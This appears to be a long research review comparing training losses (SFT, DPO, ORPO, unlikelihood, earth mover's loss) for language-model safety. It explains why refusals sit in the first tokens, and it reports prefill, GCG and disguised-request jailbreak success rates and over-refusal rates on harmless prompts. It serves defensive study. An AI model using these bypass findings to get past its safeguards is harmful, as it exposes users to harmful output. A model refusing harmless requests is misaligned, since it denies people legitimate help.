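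There is some reason to doubt that half. A token that the base model considers nearly certain gets almost no downward push at first, as the theorem requires. But the push grows as the token's probability falls, whereas under SFT the push on a supplied token fades as the token becomes likelier. The theorem avoids this problem by restricting how far training may go. DPO's own weight also shrinks as the pair separates, so we would need to measure which effect is larger over a long training run.

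### Two other explanations

Bach and colleagues also attribute the effect to the gradient, but they trace its weakness to the order of the tokens. In their account, a late token's loss passes back through a longer chain of dependencies, which dilutes it. They add that the parameters that shape early tokens also receive contributions from every later term in the loss. Bach and colleagues expect the same pattern with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

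This seems too strong as a general explanation. Pretraining uses the same sum over positions, yet models learn to predict late tokens at least as well as early ones. A transformer (the usual design of a language model) also passes every position through the same number of layers. Some factor specific to safety training is needed to explain why late tokens barely change, and a plausible one is that the base model can already continue a refusal.

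Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, makes the strongest case that the objective itself is at fault. He studies training that lowers the expected harm of the model's own answers while penalising distance from the base model. Let h_t be the harm expected of the finished answer once its first t tokens are known. Young proves that the gradient of expected harm at position t is

average over beginnings of: covariance( h_t, gradient of log p(token t) )

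If "I cannot" has already reduced the expected harm to zero, the next token doesn't change h_t, so the covariance is zero and that position receives no training signal. Young uses the term "harm horizon" for the last position that still affects the outcome. He concludes that standard objectives can't produce deep alignment, however well developers optimise them.

The mathematics is sound for the objective he analyses, but SFT uses a different one. It trains on every token of a supplied refusal, whether or not that token affects the harm. He treats DPO as covered because its inventors derived it from the same kind of objective. But DPO on a fixed set of pairs pushes down the probability of every token in the rejected answer, including those that come after the harm is already determined.

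Even in reinforcement learning, the horizon, where the training signal stops, depends on the harm score. A score that rose with every slur would give a signal wherever a slur could appear. If the score only measures whether the model helped with the request, it gives no signal about the wording of a refusal or of an answer already certain to count as harmful. Developers typically train such scorers on labelled answers, so part of what looks like a property of the objective comes from the labels.

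### Which tokens rise and which fall

In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the ten tokens whose probability rises most include the comma, "or", "Such" and "but", along with the refusal words named in the first section, such as "I" and "cannot". The comma came third, probably because the score is a plain difference in probability, which favours common tokens. The score also averages over all positions, so the list doesn't show where in the answer the tokens rose.

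In the same paper, Wang and colleagues completely blocked the 50 highest-ranked tokens in the base model, and attack success rose from 33.5% to 41.5%. Blocking 50 random tokens raised it only to 34.0%. Most answers still counted as safe, so the model must have had other ways to refuse or give useless answers.

For the tokens that fall, the closest thing to a list comes from Bach and colleagues. They define a base-favored token as one to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does in the same context. In harmful contexts they counted about 45 of these per position in the first three positions and 35 from the sixteenth on. In harmless contexts the figures were 30 and 25. (They name Llama-3.1-8B as the base and Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the aligned model. Those belong to different releases, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with safety.)

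A base-favored token is one that safety training made less likely, and some tokens must become less likely whenever others become more likely. The presence of such tokens therefore doesn't support Bach and colleagues' interpretation that safety training stopped halfway. The list of these tokens is still interesting because its most frequent entries were punctuation, formatting marks and common words, with few explicitly harmful terms.

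This suggests that post-training shifts style across the whole vocabulary and doesn't work like a blocklist. It is weaker evidence that harmful words kept their probability. A comma can appear on the list in every context, while the name of a chemical is a likely next word in only a handful of answers. The chemical would therefore rank low in a list ordered by how often each token appears, even if its probability had fallen sharply in those answers.

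They also amplified these differences while the model was writing. At each step, they lowered the logit of every token the base model favored, in proportion to how much the aligned model had already lowered it. When they supplied the first four tokens of a harmful answer, this reduced attack success from 47.5% to 0.2%. The method can only amplify existing differences, so post-training must have shifted the model's predictions for the fifth and later tokens at least slightly toward safety.

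### Where the examples put the refusal

DPO shows the same decline with position, at least for general answer quality. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi (a different Qi), Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that a DPO model differs from its reference model most in the early tokens of an answer. They also shortened the answers in preference datasets before training. A reward model trained on one full dataset scored 75.85% on a standard benchmark. A model trained on only the first 40% of each answer scored 76.35%, and one trained on the first quarter scored 69.92%. In these datasets you can usually tell which answer is better from its beginning, so a preference loss gets most of its training signal there.

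Safety data are even more front-loaded. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) uses the term "refusal position bias" for the consistent appearance of phrases such as "Sorry" and "I cannot" within the first few tokens of refusals in safety datasets. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) sampled 256 examples from one widely used safety dataset and found that most refusals in it open with a stock phrase and then give a reason. Qi, Panda and colleagues point out that human writers would hardly produce anything else, because people don't naturally write half the instructions for a bomb and then decline to help. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning that could be penalized.

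If the training examples determine where the divergence occurs, moving the decision to refuse within the answer should move the divergence too. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a method for defending against harmful multi-turn conversations, has the model write an assessment before it decides whether to refuse. The divergence between aligned and unaligned models that both follow this format spreads over the assessment, peaks near the token that carries the decision and fades afterwards. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, also reports a divergence from the base model that stays high throughout answers to harmful prompts and low on general ones. It trains with rewards as well as a new kind of answer, so its result can't separate the effect of the loss function from that of the training data.

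A loss can also control which positions change most if its formula depends on position. Qi, Panda and colleagues used such a loss to protect an aligned model during later fine-tuning. They multiplied the cross-entropy gradient at each token by a weight that starts at 1 and falls as the token becomes more likely than it was in the original model. The weight falls quickly for tokens two to five and very slowly after the fifth. When a token's probability has grown about sevenfold, the weight is 0.04 at the second position but 0.90 at the tenth.

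Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on dialogue summaries with ordinary cross-entropy raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 23.4%. The weighted loss raised it only to 3.2%, with nearly the same summary quality. On Gemma, the rate stayed near 2% with either loss, leaving little for the weighting to prevent. Standard SFT and DPO don't use these weights, so this result shows what a loss could do but doesn't explain why changes concentrate in the first words under the usual losses.

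### Changing the examples to reach further in

The most direct test keeps the cross-entropy loss and changes the training text. Qi, Panda and colleagues built 256 triplets of a harmful instruction, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model trained on the refusal directly after the instruction. The other half, they put the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal, so the text switched mid-answer to "I cannot fulfill your request". The loss counted only the refusal. They also mixed in harmless instructions with the model's own earlier answers to preserve its other behaviour. They started from Llama-2-7B-Chat because its original training data weren't public.

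After this training, the model diverged much more from the base model at later positions in harmful answers. As the researchers note, KL divergence does not show the direction of a change, so they also checked what the model wrote. When they supplied the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer, the original model continued with a harmful answer 56.1% of the time and the retrained one 3.4%. General ability changed little. The score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, rose from 46.3 to 46.6, and the score on AlpacaEval, which rates answers to everyday instructions, fell from 51.8 to 49.5.

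This comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of the harmful beginnings, because the retrained model also had extra training on refusals. Lyu and colleagues controlled for this by running SFT from the same chat model on the same 256 instructions and refusals, with and without 50 tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal. They then supplied the first 25 tokens of a harmful answer and looked for a refusal phrase in the next 50. The model trained on plain refusals produced no refusal phrase in 75.3% of cases, compared with 3.8% for the model trained with harmful beginnings. With 100 tokens supplied, far more than either model had seen in this training, the failure rates were 84.3% and 20.9%.

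A third model was trained on refusals interrupted partway through by a harmful passage. When Lyu and colleagues tested it with a 25-token interruption, it failed to resume refusing in 2.7% of cases, while the model trained only on harmful beginnings failed in 18.4%. All three models were trained with cross-entropy on refusals, but the ability to resume refusing appeared mainly in the kind of context where the training examples had demonstrated it.

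Young also derives a loss with the same purpose, which penalizes the model for giving too little probability to words such as "Sorry" partway into a harmful answer. Past the harm horizon, the optimum under this penalty raises the log-odds of such words by a fixed amount. A penalty strength of 5 would raise a group of words from 1% probability to 60%. But this loss also needs new text, because someone has to supply the harmful beginnings on which to compute the penalty. Young presents it as a theoretical basis for the data augmentation that had already worked.

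Both methods suppress harmful words deep inside an answer by making a refusal more likely there. In Young's solution, this is the only source of suppression, so the ratio between the probabilities of a crude word and its polite synonym doesn't change, as with the boosted logits in the first section.

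## Same data, different loss

Training on harmful beginnings changes the text but not the loss. The reverse experiment, which keeps the text and changes the loss, is harder to run without changing anything else, so any difference between the resulting models needs to be checked for other causes.

### One dataset, three kinds of training

The fullest comparison comes from Nguyen and colleagues, whose result for Gemma-2-9B appeared in the first section. They took Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and trained each in three ways, with the same learning rate, the same batch size and three passes over the data. One version had plain SFT. Another had SFT on answers that begin with written reasoning, generated by GPT-4o, about whether the request is harmful. The last had ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), which needs no reference model. Its loss on a preference pair is

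loss = −log P(chosen) − λ × log σ( log odds(chosen) − log odds(rejected) )

Here log P is an answer's average log-probability per token, the odds are P ÷ (1 − P), and λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term is the cross-entropy of SFT, so ORPO is SFT on the chosen answers plus a term that widens the gap between their odds and those of the rejected answers. Nguyen and colleagues set λ to 0.1. If P is 0.5 for both answers when training starts, the second term pushes the rejected answer down a tenth as strongly as cross-entropy pushes the chosen one up (0.1 for λ, times ½ from the logistic function, times 2 from the odds).

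They tested the models on 420 harmful prompts from StrongREJECT, some plain and others written as role play or scrambled text, and 2,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak. A safety classifier, LlamaGuard-3, judged the answers. To measure over-refusal, they counted stock refusal phrases in answers to 250 harmless XSTest prompts, such as a question about where to buy a can of Coke.

| Model | Training | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Over-refusal, XSTest |
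|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 65.5% | 55.5% | 6.0% |
| | SFT | 34.3% | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 6.7% | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 1.2% | 21.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 72.1% | 59.1% | 0.4% |
| | SFT | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 0.0% | 3.4% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 33.3% | 51.2% | 17.2% |
| | SFT | 7.4% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
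| | SFT with reasoning | 4.3% | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 3.8% | 18.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO had the lowest attack success throughout, although its half-point lead over reasoning SFT for Qwen on StrongREJECT is well within the margin of error. The difference between ORPO and SFT was especially large for Llama in role play, where 65% of attacks still succeeded after SFT and almost none after ORPO. ORPO also refused fewer harmless prompts than plain SFT in all three models.

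Qwen started with a lower attack success rate on StrongREJECT than the other two models. Nguyen and colleagues call it a base model, but it has a reasoning mode that they had to switch off for SFT and ORPO. That suggests it had already had some post-training, so its results may reflect a second round of safety training.

### What changed besides the loss

SFT and ORPO used the same starting models and settings but different text, although Nguyen and colleagues write that only the training objective varied. ORPO's 11,179 prompts came from matching the 4,000 safety prompts against a larger dataset, so many must be repeats with different answers. The total is too small to include the 16,000 harmless prompts that SFT used, so unless Nguyen and colleagues counted those separately, ORPO trained on safety data alone. In that case, it would have processed about 33,500 safety examples over three passes,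 each with a rejected answer, compared with 12,000 safety examples for SFT.

ORPO refused less than SFT on the harmless prompts, although more safety data and less harmless data would normally make a model refuse too much. The amount of safety data therefore can't explain the whole result. The rejected answers or the chosen ones might explain it. Many safe answers in a preference dataset give harmless advice without any stock refusal, and a model that learned from them would use few of the phrases counted as refusals. Nguyen and colleagues don't say whether the chosen answers were the same text that SFT used.

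Llama also scored lower on general knowledge after ORPO than after SFT, answering 28.5% of 200 MMLU questions correctly compared with 35.5%. The lack of harmless examples could cause this, but so could the preference term.

Running ORPO with λ set to zero on the same 11,179 prompts would have settled much of this. That setting reduces ORPO to SFT on its chosen answers, so comparing it with the full ORPO run would have shown how much the rejected answers and the loss term that uses them contribute, apart from the other changes in the data.

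The reasoning version is a better test of the data explanation because it uses the same loss as plain SFT but different target text. On StrongREJECT, the new text lowered Llama's attack success from 34.3% to 6.7%. That drop is 83% as large as the drop from SFT to ORPO, and the equivalent figure for Gemma is 75%. On WildJailbreak, however, the figures are only 10% for Llama and 14% for Gemma, and Qwen did slightly worse with reasoning than without.

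So changing the text had nearly as much effect as switching to ORPO on one benchmark, but very little on the other. Part of the reason may be that the model can misjudge a well-disguised request even when it reasons in writing. In one WildJailbreak example, the request was for social media posts hinting that a public figure had joined the January 6 crowd. In its reasoning, the Llama model classified this as creative writing and labeled it safe, then wrote the posts.

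All of this is evidence about P(comply). The ORPO models may also use milder words when they comply, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure wording. The loss explanation predicts this softening for words that occur in rejected answers.

### Refusal inside the models

Nguyen and colleagues also compared how the trained models represent refusal internally. They ran 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts through each model. For each layer, they averaged the activations (the vectors the layer outputs) for each kind of prompt and subtracted one average from the other to get a refusal direction. They then measured the angle between the refusal directions of differently trained models.

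Every kind of training moved the direction away from the starting model's. In all three model families, the SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than either was to the reasoning SFT direction. In Gemma's late layers, the cosine similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions fell only from 0.8 to 0.72, where 1 means identical directions.

They conclude that the objective shapes refusal, and not just the training data. But the models group by the kind of text they trained on. Plain SFT and reasoning SFT share a loss and have dissimilar directions, while SFT and ORPO have different losses and fairly similar directions. On this measure, adding reasoning to the answers mattered more than adding a preference term. (Some of the difference may come from timing, since a model that reasons first can put off the decision to refuse until after the reasoning.)

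Nguyen and colleagues also used this direction to steer the Gemma ORPO model away from refusal. Shifting the model's activations along it reduced over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4%, while attack success on a sample of 250 WildJailbreak prompts rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. About a third of the needless refusals therefore came from a general tendency to refuse that the model could lose without becoming much less safe. The experiment doesn't show whether the shift also makes the model's wording cruder.

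### Two preference losses on identical pairs

Comparing two preference losses avoids the problem of the rejected answers, because both losses use them. Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath (2025) did this in *Value Drifts*, using synthetic preference pairs to control which values the data favored. Different preference algorithms produced models with different values even when the pairs were the same, so the loss can have an effect of its own.

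The comparison doesn't show how a preference loss differs from SFT. It also concerns values rather than vocabulary, and two models can take opposite sides of a moral question in equally polite language.

### Adding DPO to SFT in Hausa

An experiment in Hausa, a West African language, varied both the training data and the training method. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 preference pairs machine-translated from PKU-SafeRLHF. Human editors corrected 3,000 of them (the "gold" set) and left the other 7,000 unchanged (the "silver" set). The researchers used SFT to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one on the gold set alone and one on both sets, then ran DPO on each. Gemini judged the answers to 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. The last two columns are scores from 0 to 1.

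| Training | False refusals | Helpfulness | Language quality on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 0.256 | 0.021 |
| SFT, gold | 40.5% | 0.180 | 0.238 |
| SFT, gold and silver | 24.5% | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| SFT then DPO, gold | 11.0% | 0.255 | 0.023 |
| SFT then DPO, gold and silver | 11.0% | 0.235 | 0.036 |

Adding the silver data cut false refusals by 16 points under SFT but made no difference after DPO. Lemofouet and colleagues explain that the silver pairs contrast two safe answers, which provides little training signal for a preference loss, while SFT can use any reasonable Hausa answer. If so, how much the data contribute depends on the loss. The silver data also more than tripled the number of examples, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of data quality from that of quantity.

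The DPO rows can't show what happens when DPO replaces SFT, because DPO is an extra training stage here. They also look suspiciously like the row for the original model. False refusals, helpfulness and language quality all return almost to their original levels, and some of the sample answers are nearly identical. When asked in Hausa what DAHU is (a dish made from millet), the original model and both DPO models answered in Chinese, while the SFT models answered in Hausa.

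Lemofouet and colleagues attribute the loss of fluency to the DPO objective, which rewards a gap in probability between two answers and doesn't reward good Hausa. That could make the models' Hausa worse, but it doesn't explain why they would return to their state before SFT. DPO normally uses the SFT model as its reference, so nothing in the loss pulls towards the earlier version. The same pattern would appear if the small set of weights trained during SFT were somehow lost before or after the DPO stage. The published results can't rule this out, so the fall from 40.5% to 11.0% is weak evidence about DPO.

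Gemini rated every model, including the untrained one, safe on all 500 harmful prompts. When a user asked how to steal candles from a shop, the untrained model described the shop, which was harmless but not a refusal. A model that can barely write Hausa will seldom write a Hausa insult, so a low probability for the insult would not show that safety training suppressed it. Any measurement of suppression must compare forbidden words with ordinary words of similar frequency.

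### Pushing harmful answers down without learning to refuse

DPO rewards a wide gap between the probabilities of two answers, however likely either is. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* that this makes DPO a poor way to teach refusal, because the gap can widen while the refusal stays unlikely.

Suppose a refusal has a probability of 1%, and DPO training makes the harmful answer about 22,000 times less likely without changing the refusal's probability. The gap between their log-probabilities has then grown by 10. With β = 0.5, the value Zhao and colleagues used, the DPO loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.007, and the weight on further updates is just over 1% of its initial value. Training has almost stopped, although the refusal's probability is still 1%. Cross-entropy on the refusal would still push its logit up with 99%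 of the maximum gradient.

DPO pushes equally hard on the chosen and rejected logits, but a log-probability can't rise above zero, while it can fall without limit. Most of a very wide gap between the two answers therefore has to come from lowering the log-probability of the rejected one.

To test the argument, Zhao and colleagues collected 400 harmful prompts. The original model wrote a refusal to each, and a jailbroken copy wrote a harmful answer. They trained the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B on these responses with several losses, always adding cross-entropy on 400 harmless instructions to preserve other abilities. One loss, negative preference optimization (NPO), lowers the probability of harmful answers relative to a reference model and uses no chosen answer. Their own loss, DOOR, adds NPO on the harmful answers to cross-entropy on the refusals. For SFT and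 DOOR, they put the start of a harmful answer before the refusal, as in the previous section.

The table gives attack success for prefill attacks and for GCG, which appends a string of characters found by automated search to the request.

| Training | Prefill, Llama | Prefill, Gemma | GCG, Llama | GCG, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 54.7% | 34.6% | 30.7% | 19.0% |
| SFT | 7.1% | 1.0% | 14.3% | 15.6% |
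| DPO | 21.0% | 6.0% | 13.3% | 14.8% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 0.9% | 9.3% | 10.6% |

DPO was much worse than SFT against prefills and very slightly better against GCG. Its weakness at refusing therefore shows mainly when an answer has already started harmfully, and even then the training text may be partly responsible. Zhao and colleagues say the SFT row was trained with harmful beginnings but don't say whether the DPO row was. In a separate ablation, training with harmful beginnings made every method safer against prefills, but it helped DPO less than SFT. NPO, which trains without a chosen answer, gave prefill results close to DPO's, as you would expect if DPO works mostly by making harmful answers less likely.

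These results agree with those of Nguyen and colleagues on the direction of the effect, but not on its size. ORPO and DOOR both combine cross-entropy on the good answer with a downward push on the bad one, and both studies found this combination safer than cross-entropy alone. The gain was 33 points for Llama in the ORPO comparison, where the prompts differed, and between 0.1 and 5 points in the DOOR comparison, where the prompts and refusals were the same. The gains aren't directly comparable, because Zhao and colleagues started from models that were already fairly safe and their SFT had the benefit of harmful beginnings. Still, the extra term seems to help much less when the data match more closely.

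Unlike the other comparisons so far, Zhao and colleagues also measured token probabilities. Using forced continuation on the training data, they gave each model the start of a harmful answer and recorded the log-probabilities of the refusal that should follow. DPO made the refusal tokens less likely than in the original model, while SFT with harmful beginnings made them much more likely. DPO had therefore lowered the probability of the chosen text in the context where a refusal was most needed, which is a clear case of likelihood displacement.

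They also computed the KL divergence from the original model at each position. DPO and NPO had changed mainly the first few tokens, while SFT with harmful beginnings had also changed later positions. Lyu and colleagues had not made this measurement for DPO. The result doesn't show that cross-entropy inherently affects later positions more, because the harmful beginnings put refusals at later positions in the training text.

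For harmful answers, Zhao and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities of the tokens at each of the first 100 positions. A variant of DOOR that gives extra weight to important refusal words, such as "cannot", lowered the log-probabilities of the later harmful tokens the most. They suggest that this is because the variant does less to raise the probability of ordinary words that refusals and harmful answers share. That's a plausible account of how the loss could affect wording. But most tokens in a harmful answer are ordinary words too, so the average could fall a long way without much change to the few that make the answer dangerous or obscene.

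### Changing only the strength of the penalty

The loss can also vary within a single method. In *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025) used DPO throughout but varied the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its reference model. They started from a copy of Alpaca-7B, ran DPO on the helpfulness rankings in PKU-SafeRLHF, and then ran it on the safety rankings with a range of penalties. Every safety run could therefore use the same pairs, with the same rejected answers.

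For training that reaches its optimum, the effect of the penalty has a simple form:

p_new(answer) ∝ p_old(answer) × exp( g(answer) ÷ κ )

The score g measures how safe the answer is according to the preferences in the data, and κ, which Tran and Wachi's group write as β/λ, is the strength of the penalty. The data determine which answers gain or lose relative probability, and κ controls the size of the change. If one penalty reduces an answer's relative probability to 13.5% of its old value, halving the penalty reduces it to 1.8% of that value, because the factor is squared. The effects of the loss and the data multiply in this formula, so neither has a fixed share of the suppression.

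Real training stops well before the optimum, here after 100 to 300 steps, but the results went in the predicted direction. A smaller penalty made the model safer on adult content, its weakest category, and had a larger effect than training for longer. It also often made the model less helpful, and the smallest penalties combined with long training sometimes produced garbled text.

To find out why helpfulness fell, Tran and colleagues built 500 prompts and partial answers from random words. At each of the first 20 positions in the answer, they calculated

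bias = average of ( logits after safety training − logits before )

On random prompts, which contain no request to refuse, the logits of negative words such as "None" and "Unfortunately" had still risen much more than the average logit, and the rise was larger when the penalty was smaller. The model had learned, in part, to favor refusal words whatever the prompt.

They then removed this part by subtracting the bias from the logits during generation. This reduced refusals of harmless prompts and left the model about as safe on harmful ones. For one model, the helpfulness win rate against the starting SFT model rose from 59% to 67%. Some answers lost their negative opening but were still unhelpful, so the tendency wasn't limited to the first words.

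Tran and colleagues also removed nearly 2,000 samples whose answers began with negative keywords, retrained, and found a similar bias. They conclude that the bias comes from safety alignment itself rather than from particular tokens in the dataset. This supports the loss explanation, with two caveats. The plots show models trained for 200 steps on the original data but 300 on the filtered data, so longer training may have made up for a weaker signal. The filter also caught only answers that began with those keywords, so the remaining pairs would still favor answers that decline in other words or a sentence later. A model that already associates declining with "Unfortunately" could learn to use the word from those pairs.

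A different change to the data made the model significantly safer. Tran and colleagues kept the training settings the same but removed the 577 pairs, about 2% of the total, in which a classifier rated the chosen answer clearly less safe than the rejected one. The trade-off between safety and helpfulness stayed about the same, so a developer could have reached a similar balance by keeping the original data and weakening the penalty.

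The bias calculation gives a number for every token in the vocabulary, including slurs and explicit terms. Tran and colleagues report the numbers for groups of negative words, the tokens with the largest changes and the vocabulary as a whole. Looking up slurs and explicit terms in the same results would show whether a smaller penalty lowers their logits directly or only raises the logits of refusal words. Random prompts would show only the part of the change that is the same in every context, so the test would also need sentences in which a slur or explicit term is the natural next word.

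## Losses applied to the unsafe text itself

In some experiments, every model trains on text that contains the unsafe words, and researchers change only whether the loss raises the probability of those words, lowers it or ignores the words. These experiments test the loss explanation most directly, although their training text is quite different from a set of refusals.

### Unlikelihood training

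A simple loss for making a chosen word less likely dates from 2019 and had nothing to do with safety. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. At each position they listed the tokens that had already appeared, apart from the correct next one, and added a penalty for them to cross-entropy:

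loss = −log p(supplied token) − α × ( sum of log( 1 − p(c) ) over the listed tokens c )

The second part is the unlikelihood loss, weighted by α. The penalty for a listed token is zero when the model assigns it zero probability and grows without limit as that probability approaches 1.

Suppose the list contains a single token n, and take the unlikelihood part alone with α = 1. One step then changes the logits as follows:

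change in z_n = −η × p_n

change in z_i = η × p_n × p_i ÷ (1 − p_n), for every other token i

This is the reversed cross-entropy step from the four-word example, multiplied by p_n ÷ (1 − p_n). With η = 1, it lowers the blunt word's probability from 0.300 to 0.212, while the reversed step lowered it to 0.125. Squeezing also nearly disappears, since the refusal's probability falls only from 0.100 to 0.099.

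Suppose the training text contains a slur to which the model gives a probability of 0.001. Cross-entropy raises the slur's logit by 0.999η. Masking, which leaves that position out of the loss, doesn't change it. Unlikelihood lowers it by 0.001η. For a word this improbable, nearly all of unlikelihood's benefit over cross-entropy comes from no longer raising the logit. For a word with a probability of 0.5, the three changes are +0.5η, 0 and −0.5η, so lowering the logit contributes as much as no longer raising it.

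### Masking the loss or reversing it

In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) tried masking the loss on high-risk tokens and, in a separate variant, applying the unlikelihood loss to them. Their method, SLUNG, uses a classifier to mark these tokens but keeps them in the document so that the model can use them to predict what comes next. The model trains on all the other tokens with cross-entropy. A model that has to predict the reply to an insult should learn something about insults, even if it is never trained to write one.

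The researchers started from a late checkpoint of OLMo 1B, an open model whose developers had filtered toxic text out of its pretraining data. They repeated the last 4 billion tokens of its training with about 212 million tokens of Reddit text mixed in, all from documents that had failed the toxicity filter. A classifier sorted the Reddit sentences into three groups. The last column below gives perplexity on new, non-toxic Reddit text. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

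| Version | Non-toxic sentences | Possibly toxic | Definitely toxic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk baseline | Cross-entropy | Left out | Left out | 17.19 |
| Toxic baseline | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy | 17.41 |
| Masked | Cross-entropy | Masked | Masked | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy | Unlikelihood | 17.91 |

They then had each model continue 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence beginnings that can lead to toxic text, and scored the results with an automatic toxicity detector. The toxic baseline wrote significantly more toxic text than any other version. To test how well each model understood toxicity, they trained a simple classifier to recognize toxic comments from the model's internal state. The classifier worked better with either SLUNG variant than with the toxic baseline, and it worked no better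 with the low-risk baseline than with the original model. SLUNG's advantages remained after instruction tuning on 150,000 examples.

The toxic baseline and the unlikelihood version differ only in the loss on definitely toxic sentences, so the loss explains the difference in their output. It also explains the rise in perplexity from 17.41 to 17.91. Training against toxic Reddit text made harmless Reddit text less likely too, as we would expect if the two share parameters.

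The masking and unlikelihood variants differed in how they treated the possibly toxic sentences as well as in the negative term, so comparing them does not isolate that term's effect. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues had found that applying unlikelihood to those sentences slightly damaged the model. Their second experiment avoids this problem. They fine-tuned OLMo 1B on answers about fictional authors, marked the authors' names as high-risk in both variants, and then asked the models questions about the authors.

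| Training | Answers with an author's name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Cross-entropy on everything | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Unlikelihood on names | 1.5% | 22.3% |

Masking made names about eight times rarer than they were with cross-entropy on everything, and adding the negative term made them nearly three times rarer again. Masking accounts for 92% of the total drop in percentage points.

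Masking also brought the rate far below the untrained model's 57.5%, although no term in the loss penalized a name. The untrained model often copied the name from the question, whereas the masked model, asked what Roshni Rahman was best known for, began "She is best known for". This is probably because the training answers also contain pronouns and openings without a name, and cross-entropy made those more likely. If so, most of the suppression came from ordinary training on the rest of the text. Names are harmless, unlike slurs. A slur in ordinary prose is also far less likely to come up than a name that appears in the question, so by the formula above, the negative term should matter even less for the slur.

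The amount of toxic text still matters with masking. In smaller runs with 20 to 320 million toxic tokens, the masked models became somewhat more toxic as the amount grew, though much less so than models trained with cross-entropy on all the text. Some of that increase may come from toxic sentences that the classifier missed.

Masking a single token can also affect behavior beyond that token. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) compares two models trained on identical text containing an invented label. For one model, the loss skipped every position where the label was the next token. After fine-tuning on risky advice, that model was markedly safer than the other. The researchers say they don't understand why. The label isn't an unsafe word, so this result doesn't show how masking affects the probability of slurs.

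### A penalty that spreads to similar words

Unlikelihood training treats every unlisted token as equally acceptable, including close synonyms of the bad one. *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (Lu, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) introduces a loss that takes meaning into account. It is based on the earth mover's distance, which measures how far probability must move, at minimum, to turn one distribution into another. The distance between two tokens is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, the vectors that represent them in the model. An unsafe answer supplies one token at each position, so the earth mover's distance there is the average distance from all tokens to that one, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them. Training is designed to increase this distance.

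In practice they use a related quantity, which they derive as a lower bound with a constant factor dropped:

loss = −‖ e(unsafe token) − sum of p_i × e_i over the vocabulary ‖²

Here e_i is the embedding of token i, scaled to length 1. The sum is the average embedding of the model's predicted next token, and training moves that average away from the unsafe token. The full training objective adds this loss, weighted by λ, to ordinary cross-entropy on harmless instructions.

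In the four-word example, the mild and blunt words again have a similarity of 0.8, and all other pairs have a similarity of zero. Unlikelihood raises the mild word's logit five times as much as the refusal's, because the mild word was five times as likely to begin with. The earth mover's loss raises both by the same amount, because the mild word's similarity to the blunt one offsets its higher initial probability.

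Lu and colleagues trained four base models on 20,000 harmless instructions and up to 1,000 unsafe answers that the models themselves wrote after ordinary instruction tuning. Their baseline applies the unlikelihood formula, −log(1 − P(unsafe answer)), to whole answers. Their comparison also includes Safety-Tuned Llamas, an earlier method that uses cross-entropy on safe answers to toxic prompts. The table shows the total number of harmful answers to 518 prompts from four benchmarks.

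| Model | Safety examples | Safe answers, cross-entropy | Unsafe answers, unlikelihood | Unsafe answers, earth mover's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 1,000 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| | 100 | 80 | 55 | 5 |
| Llama 13B | 1,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| | 100 | 75 | 74 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | 100 | 78 | 62 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| | 100 | 88 | 16 | 10 |

With 1,000 examples, the choice among the three methods hardly matters. With 100 examples, or 0.5% of the number of harmless instructions, the earth mover's loss does much better than unlikelihood applied to the same unsafe answers for three of the four models. A better loss can therefore partly make up for a shortage of data. Most of the failures with 100 examples came from the I-CoNa benchmark, which asks for hateful speech.

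The comparison has two weaknesses. Lu and colleagues tuned λ separately for each loss and each amount of data, so the tuning may explain some of the gap. They also used OpenAI's moderation tool both to choose the unsafe training answers and to judge the results. A model can score well by avoiding whatever that tool flags, which may mean removing crude wording from an answer that remains just as helpful to a criminal.

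Not every loss with a term for unsafe text worked. KTO, a preference loss that doesn't need paired examples, did not make the models similarly safe on the same data. It also produced worse answers to everyday instructions. For Llama 7B, a judge model preferred the KTO model's answers to a reference model's 35% of the time, compared with 54% for unlikelihood and 57% for the earth mover's loss.

### Over-refusal without any refusals

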